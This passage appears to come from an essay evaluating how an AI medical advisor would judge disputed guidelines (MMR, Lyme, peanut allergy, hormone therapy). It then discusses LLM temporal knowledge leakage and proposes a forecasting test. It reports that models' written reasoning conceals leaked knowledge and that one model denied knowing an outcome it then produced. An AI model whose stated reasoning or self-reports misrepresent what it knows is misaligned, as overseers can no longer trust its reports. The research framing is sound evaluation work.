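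The later evidence strongly supports that answer. *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. The rate was 7% lower in vaccinated children, with a margin of error from 15% lower to 2% higher. Listening to the dissenters left more children unvaccinated. In the British families studied in *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children*, MMR uptake fell from 93% in 1993–1998 to 87% in 1999–2004.

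Critics of vaccines have also found real errors. *Examples of Outcome Reporting Bias in Vaccine Studies*, a paper that sides with them, describes a study that found no significant difference in blood mercury between 82 autistic children and 55 others (p = .15). Outsiders found a statistical mistake and calculated p = .024, and the original researchers then corrected their figure to .056. This resembles the reanalysis of PACE, but PACE's faults mattered far more because it was among the main supports for GET. A mistake in a study of 137 children barely affects the conclusion about vaccines, which rests on comparisons of hundreds of thousands of children.

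The second dispute is about people who have fatigue and pain long after treatment for Lyme disease. Some of them, and a few doctors, attribute these symptoms to a lasting infection. In 2010, the main US guideline for infectious disease specialists advised against long courses of antibiotics. In two American trials published together in 2001, 129 such patients had received antibiotics or a placebo for 90 days, and there was no significant difference between the groups' outcomes. Long intravenous treatment can cause serious infections, so an advisor using the method would advise against it while accepting that the symptoms are real.

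A larger Dutch trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (2016) had a similar result. All 280 patients had two weeks of intravenous antibiotics, then 12 weeks of either a placebo or one of two further antibiotic treatments. Average scores for physical health were 35.0 and 35.6 with the antibiotics and 34.8 with the placebo. The patients rated themselves, as in PACE, but they didn't know which treatment they were getting, so their expectations should have affected all three groups alike.

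### Two cases where the consensus was wrong

In 2005, a parent whose baby had severe eczema would have heard that the baby should not eat peanuts. British guidance had said so since 1998, and the American Academy of Pediatrics had advised waiting until age three since 2000, according to *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware*. Studies had consistently failed to show that avoiding allergens prevented allergy, so an advisor using the method would have had less confidence in the advice. It would still have recommended following it, because going without peanuts seemed to carry no risk.

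That was a mistake, as Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues showed in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (2015). They assigned 640 high-risk infants either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until they were five. Among those whose skin test had shown no reaction at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters became allergic. Among those with a mild reaction, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. Most of the benefit lasted to about age 12, when 15.4% of the avoidance group and 4.4% of the peanut-eating group had a peanut allergy, according to *Diet and the Food Allergy Exposome Across the Lifespan*.

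Weighing benefit against harm didn't help here because nobody had counted the harm of avoidance. Advice to avoid something looks cautious but can still do harm. This also applies to telling ME/CFS patients to rest.

The method would have done better a few years later. By the end of 2009, the official advice to avoid allergens had gone. Du Toit's team had also reported that peanut allergy was ten times as common in Jewish children in Britain as in Israeli children of similar ancestry, who typically start eating peanut at about seven months. An advisor could then have told parents that there was no good reason to delay giving peanut, and that a baby with severe eczema should have an allergy test before trying it.

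Families in the 2015 trial knew which group their children were in, just as PACE patients knew their own. That matters less for peanut allergy, because the researchers determined whether 617 children were allergic by giving them peanut under supervision.

The fourth dispute is about hormone therapy after menopause. In 1997, many doctors expected it to protect the heart, because women who took it had 30–50% fewer coronary events in observational studies. Those studies also suggested that long-term users had 8–30% more breast cancer. At typical rates of both diseases, these differences would mean about 7 to 12 fewer coronary events and 2 to 9 more breast cancers a year for every 10,000 women.

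Women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with, so an advisor should have discounted the benefit. Halving it leaves 4 to 6 coronary events prevented, too few to justify years of medication for a healthy woman. An advisor using this method would have told her not to take hormones only for her heart, and to wait for the result of a large trial that was already recruiting.

*Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reported that trial, in which 16,608 women took a combined hormone pill or a placebo. The safety board stopped it after an average of 5.2 years. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, they caused about 7 extra coronary events, 8 extra strokes, 8 extra blood clots in the lung and 8 extra invasive breast cancers, and prevented about 6 bowel cancers and 5 hip fractures.

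Even this reversal has limits, because a companion trial, *Conjugated equine estrogens and coronary heart disease*, found that oestrogen alone had no clear effect on the heart overall. Women in their fifties who took it had 37% fewer coronary events than those who did not, but the margin of error ran from 64% fewer to 8% more.

### Counting false alarms and misses

A false alarm means rejecting official advice that later evidence supported, and a miss means endorsing official advice that later evidence contradicted. The "sceptic" in the table sides with dissenters whenever they can point to a real gap or flaw. One such gap was that no comparison as large as the Danish ones existed in 2000.

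| Dispute and date | Deference | Sceptic | The method used for ME/CFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR and autism, 2000 | Right | False alarm | Right |
| Antibiotics for chronic Lyme disease, 2010 | Right | False alarm | Right |
| Avoiding peanuts, 2005 | Miss | Right | Miss, with low confidence |
| Hormones for the heart, 1997 | Miss | Right | Right, but a close call |
| Total | 2 misses | 2 false alarms | 1 miss |

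An advisor that laid out both sides without making a recommendation would have had no false alarms or misses, but it would have left parents to decide about MMR on their own.

Four cases can't show that the method is better. The hormone result depends on halving the benefit, a discount chosen by someone who knows the outcome. The cases were also selected so that the consensus was wrong in half of them. If the consensus is usually right in practice, the sceptic could produce far more false alarms than deference would produce misses.

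An advisor that defers to experts must also choose which experts to defer to, and in the United States that choice now affects the answer on MMR. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a web page that had said studies show no link between vaccines and autism. According to Good Morning America, the new text calls "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim". Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, describe an August 2026 executive order to reduce childhood vaccines, which the president publicly blamed for autism. The order also called for splitting the MMR vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said a recent study supported the split, but McDonald (2026), in *RFK Jr. Falsely Claims New Evidence Supports Splitting MMR Vaccine*, found no credible study that did.

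An advisor that deferred only to the US federal government would therefore have gone from right to wrong on vaccines, unlike one that followed the main guideline bodies and most specialists. When an official body changes its position, an advisor should check what evidence came with the change, as NICE's critics could in 2021.

### Why a model can't simply forget

A larger test would ask a model about many old disputes, giving it only the evidence available at a past date. The nearest existing work in medicine is TempoMed-Bench, in which Guan and colleagues asked models what guidelines had recommended before they were superseded. GPT-5 was right 38% of the time from memory and 52% with the better of two sets of search tools. The benchmark measures whether a model knows the old advice, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model could judge whether the advice deserved trust.

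Forecasting researchers have tried telling models to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 477 forecasting questions to nine models. Some of the events had happened before the models' training ended, and the rest came afterwards. The models did much better on the earlier events, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed just 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for politics, perhaps because elections get so much coverage. Patients, doctors and journalists wrote a great deal about NICE's reversal, so a model would probably have trouble ignoring the reversal too.

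Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. In the same study, 98.8% of the written reasoning from models trained to reason at length contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger gap in Brier score than the others (0.097 against 0.067). The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

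Asking the model what it knows doesn't work either. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) concludes that such self-reports can't prevent leaks, and gives an example from finance in which GPT-5 denied knowing an outcome and then produced the correct value.

Developers often look for leaked knowledge by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this check can't separate memory from skill. Four of five leading models failed it on questions that were all settled after their cutoffs, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. Models legitimately have more information about the period close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern. This also weakens part of Li and colleagues' evidence, since some of the gap they found may come from useful background instead of remembered outcomes. In a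 dated test, though, background from after the chosen date is also a leak.

Zhang and Stadie also calculated how much a partial memory helps. If it moves the forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest forecast to the actual outcome, the Brier score, which measures forecast error, falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, a model's honest forecast might give a recommendation a 20% chance of being overturned. If a guideline body then overturns it, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A vague memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60%, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.16. The distortion is largest when the outcome was surprising and the training text covered it well. Famous medical reversals meet both conditions, so they are the worst cases to test on.

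Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on old text. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on scientific papers, patents and web pages from no later than that year. These models fill in missing words and can't write an answer to a patient. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes further back and uses 2,344 historical events to check the model for later knowledge. Models of this kind are still small, so testing them would show little about how a leading chatbot would weigh a trial.

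Other proposals try to keep a modern model from using later knowledge. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes training the model to use only evidence from before a given date. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that checks the date of each claim in an answer and rewrites the answer if any claim dates from after the cutoff. Neither method removes later knowledge from the model, so that knowledge could still influence the forecast without appearing in the text.

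### A test that developers could run

The cleanest test uses current recommendations that guideline bodies are due to review, because nobody knows yet whether they will change. Developers would draw a random sample of them, record the model's answers now, and score those answers when the new versions come out. That takes years, so in the meantime they could use little-known revisions from after the model's training cutoff. They could also correct for leaked outcomes with an older model that can't have seen them, as Zhang and Stadie suggest.

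For each recommendation, the model would get a file with the guideline, its main trials and their protocols, and any reports of harm published by the chosen date. Someone who doesn't know the outcome should assemble the file by a fixed search rule, because someone who does may pick the most damning papers. Filtering a web search by date isn't enough, because pages can be edited later. The RACGP's page on graded exercise dates from 2015 but was changed in 2024, so a filter that used the original date would let later text into a 2018 test. Renaming the illness may not disguise the case either if the file still describes a trial of 641 patients in four groups.

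The model would then give the probability that the recommendation will survive its next review, and it would answer a patient. Graders who see only the file would check whether the answer includes the official advice, an explanation of its serious weaknesses, what is known about harm, questions about facts that would change the advice, and guidance on when to stop. Once the outcome is known, the developers would also count false alarms and misses.

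The two scores can differ. The 2012 answer on GET would do well on advice, but its 75% confidence in the guideline would give it a poor Brier score of 0.56. An advisor certain that the guideline would stand would have scored 1, the worst possible.

Confidence scores mean little without a large sample. Suppose guideline bodies overturn 10% of recommendations, and a fifth have visible weaknesses that raise that risk to 30%, while the rest have a 5% risk.

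| Forecast that the recommendation will survive | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.100 |
| Always 90% | 0.090 |
| 70% for the weak fifth, 95% for the rest | 0.080 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 |

The third forecaster correctly identifies every weak recommendation but scores only 0.01 better than one that always answers 90%. Developers would need about 575 recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

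The sample must also include advice that survived. TempoMed-Bench and ChronoEvo, Zeng and colleagues' set of guideline revisions, contain only advice that changed, so a model could get a perfect forecasting score on either by always predicting that the advice will be overturned. Neuman and colleagues' sample of 619 cardiology recommendations, 80% of which survived, is more suitable.

Developers should expect AI advisors to be overconfident. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tested how well models could predict the results of randomised trials from their protocols, using a set of 7,207 registered trials. The language models had modest success, but their 90% prediction intervals contained the true result only 58–70% of the time.

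### What the test could not measure

Guideline bodies can be wrong, and they can disagree with each other. GET would count as overturned in England but not in Australia. If the test had treated the CDC's web page as the official position, it would have penalised a model for being confident that vaccines don't cause autism. Developers could reduce this problem by scoring against large new studies where they exist, but there is no such study for GET.

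The test would also miss any mistake that nobody has corrected yet. A model that rightly doubted a recommendation would lose marks as long as the guideline body kept it. In a test that ended in 2020, the advisor most confident in GET would have scored best.

The test also wouldn't show what patients do with the advice. Someone might read the 2012 answer, skip the part about when to stop, and keep exercising through a relapse. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to give the answers to patients and follow them for months.
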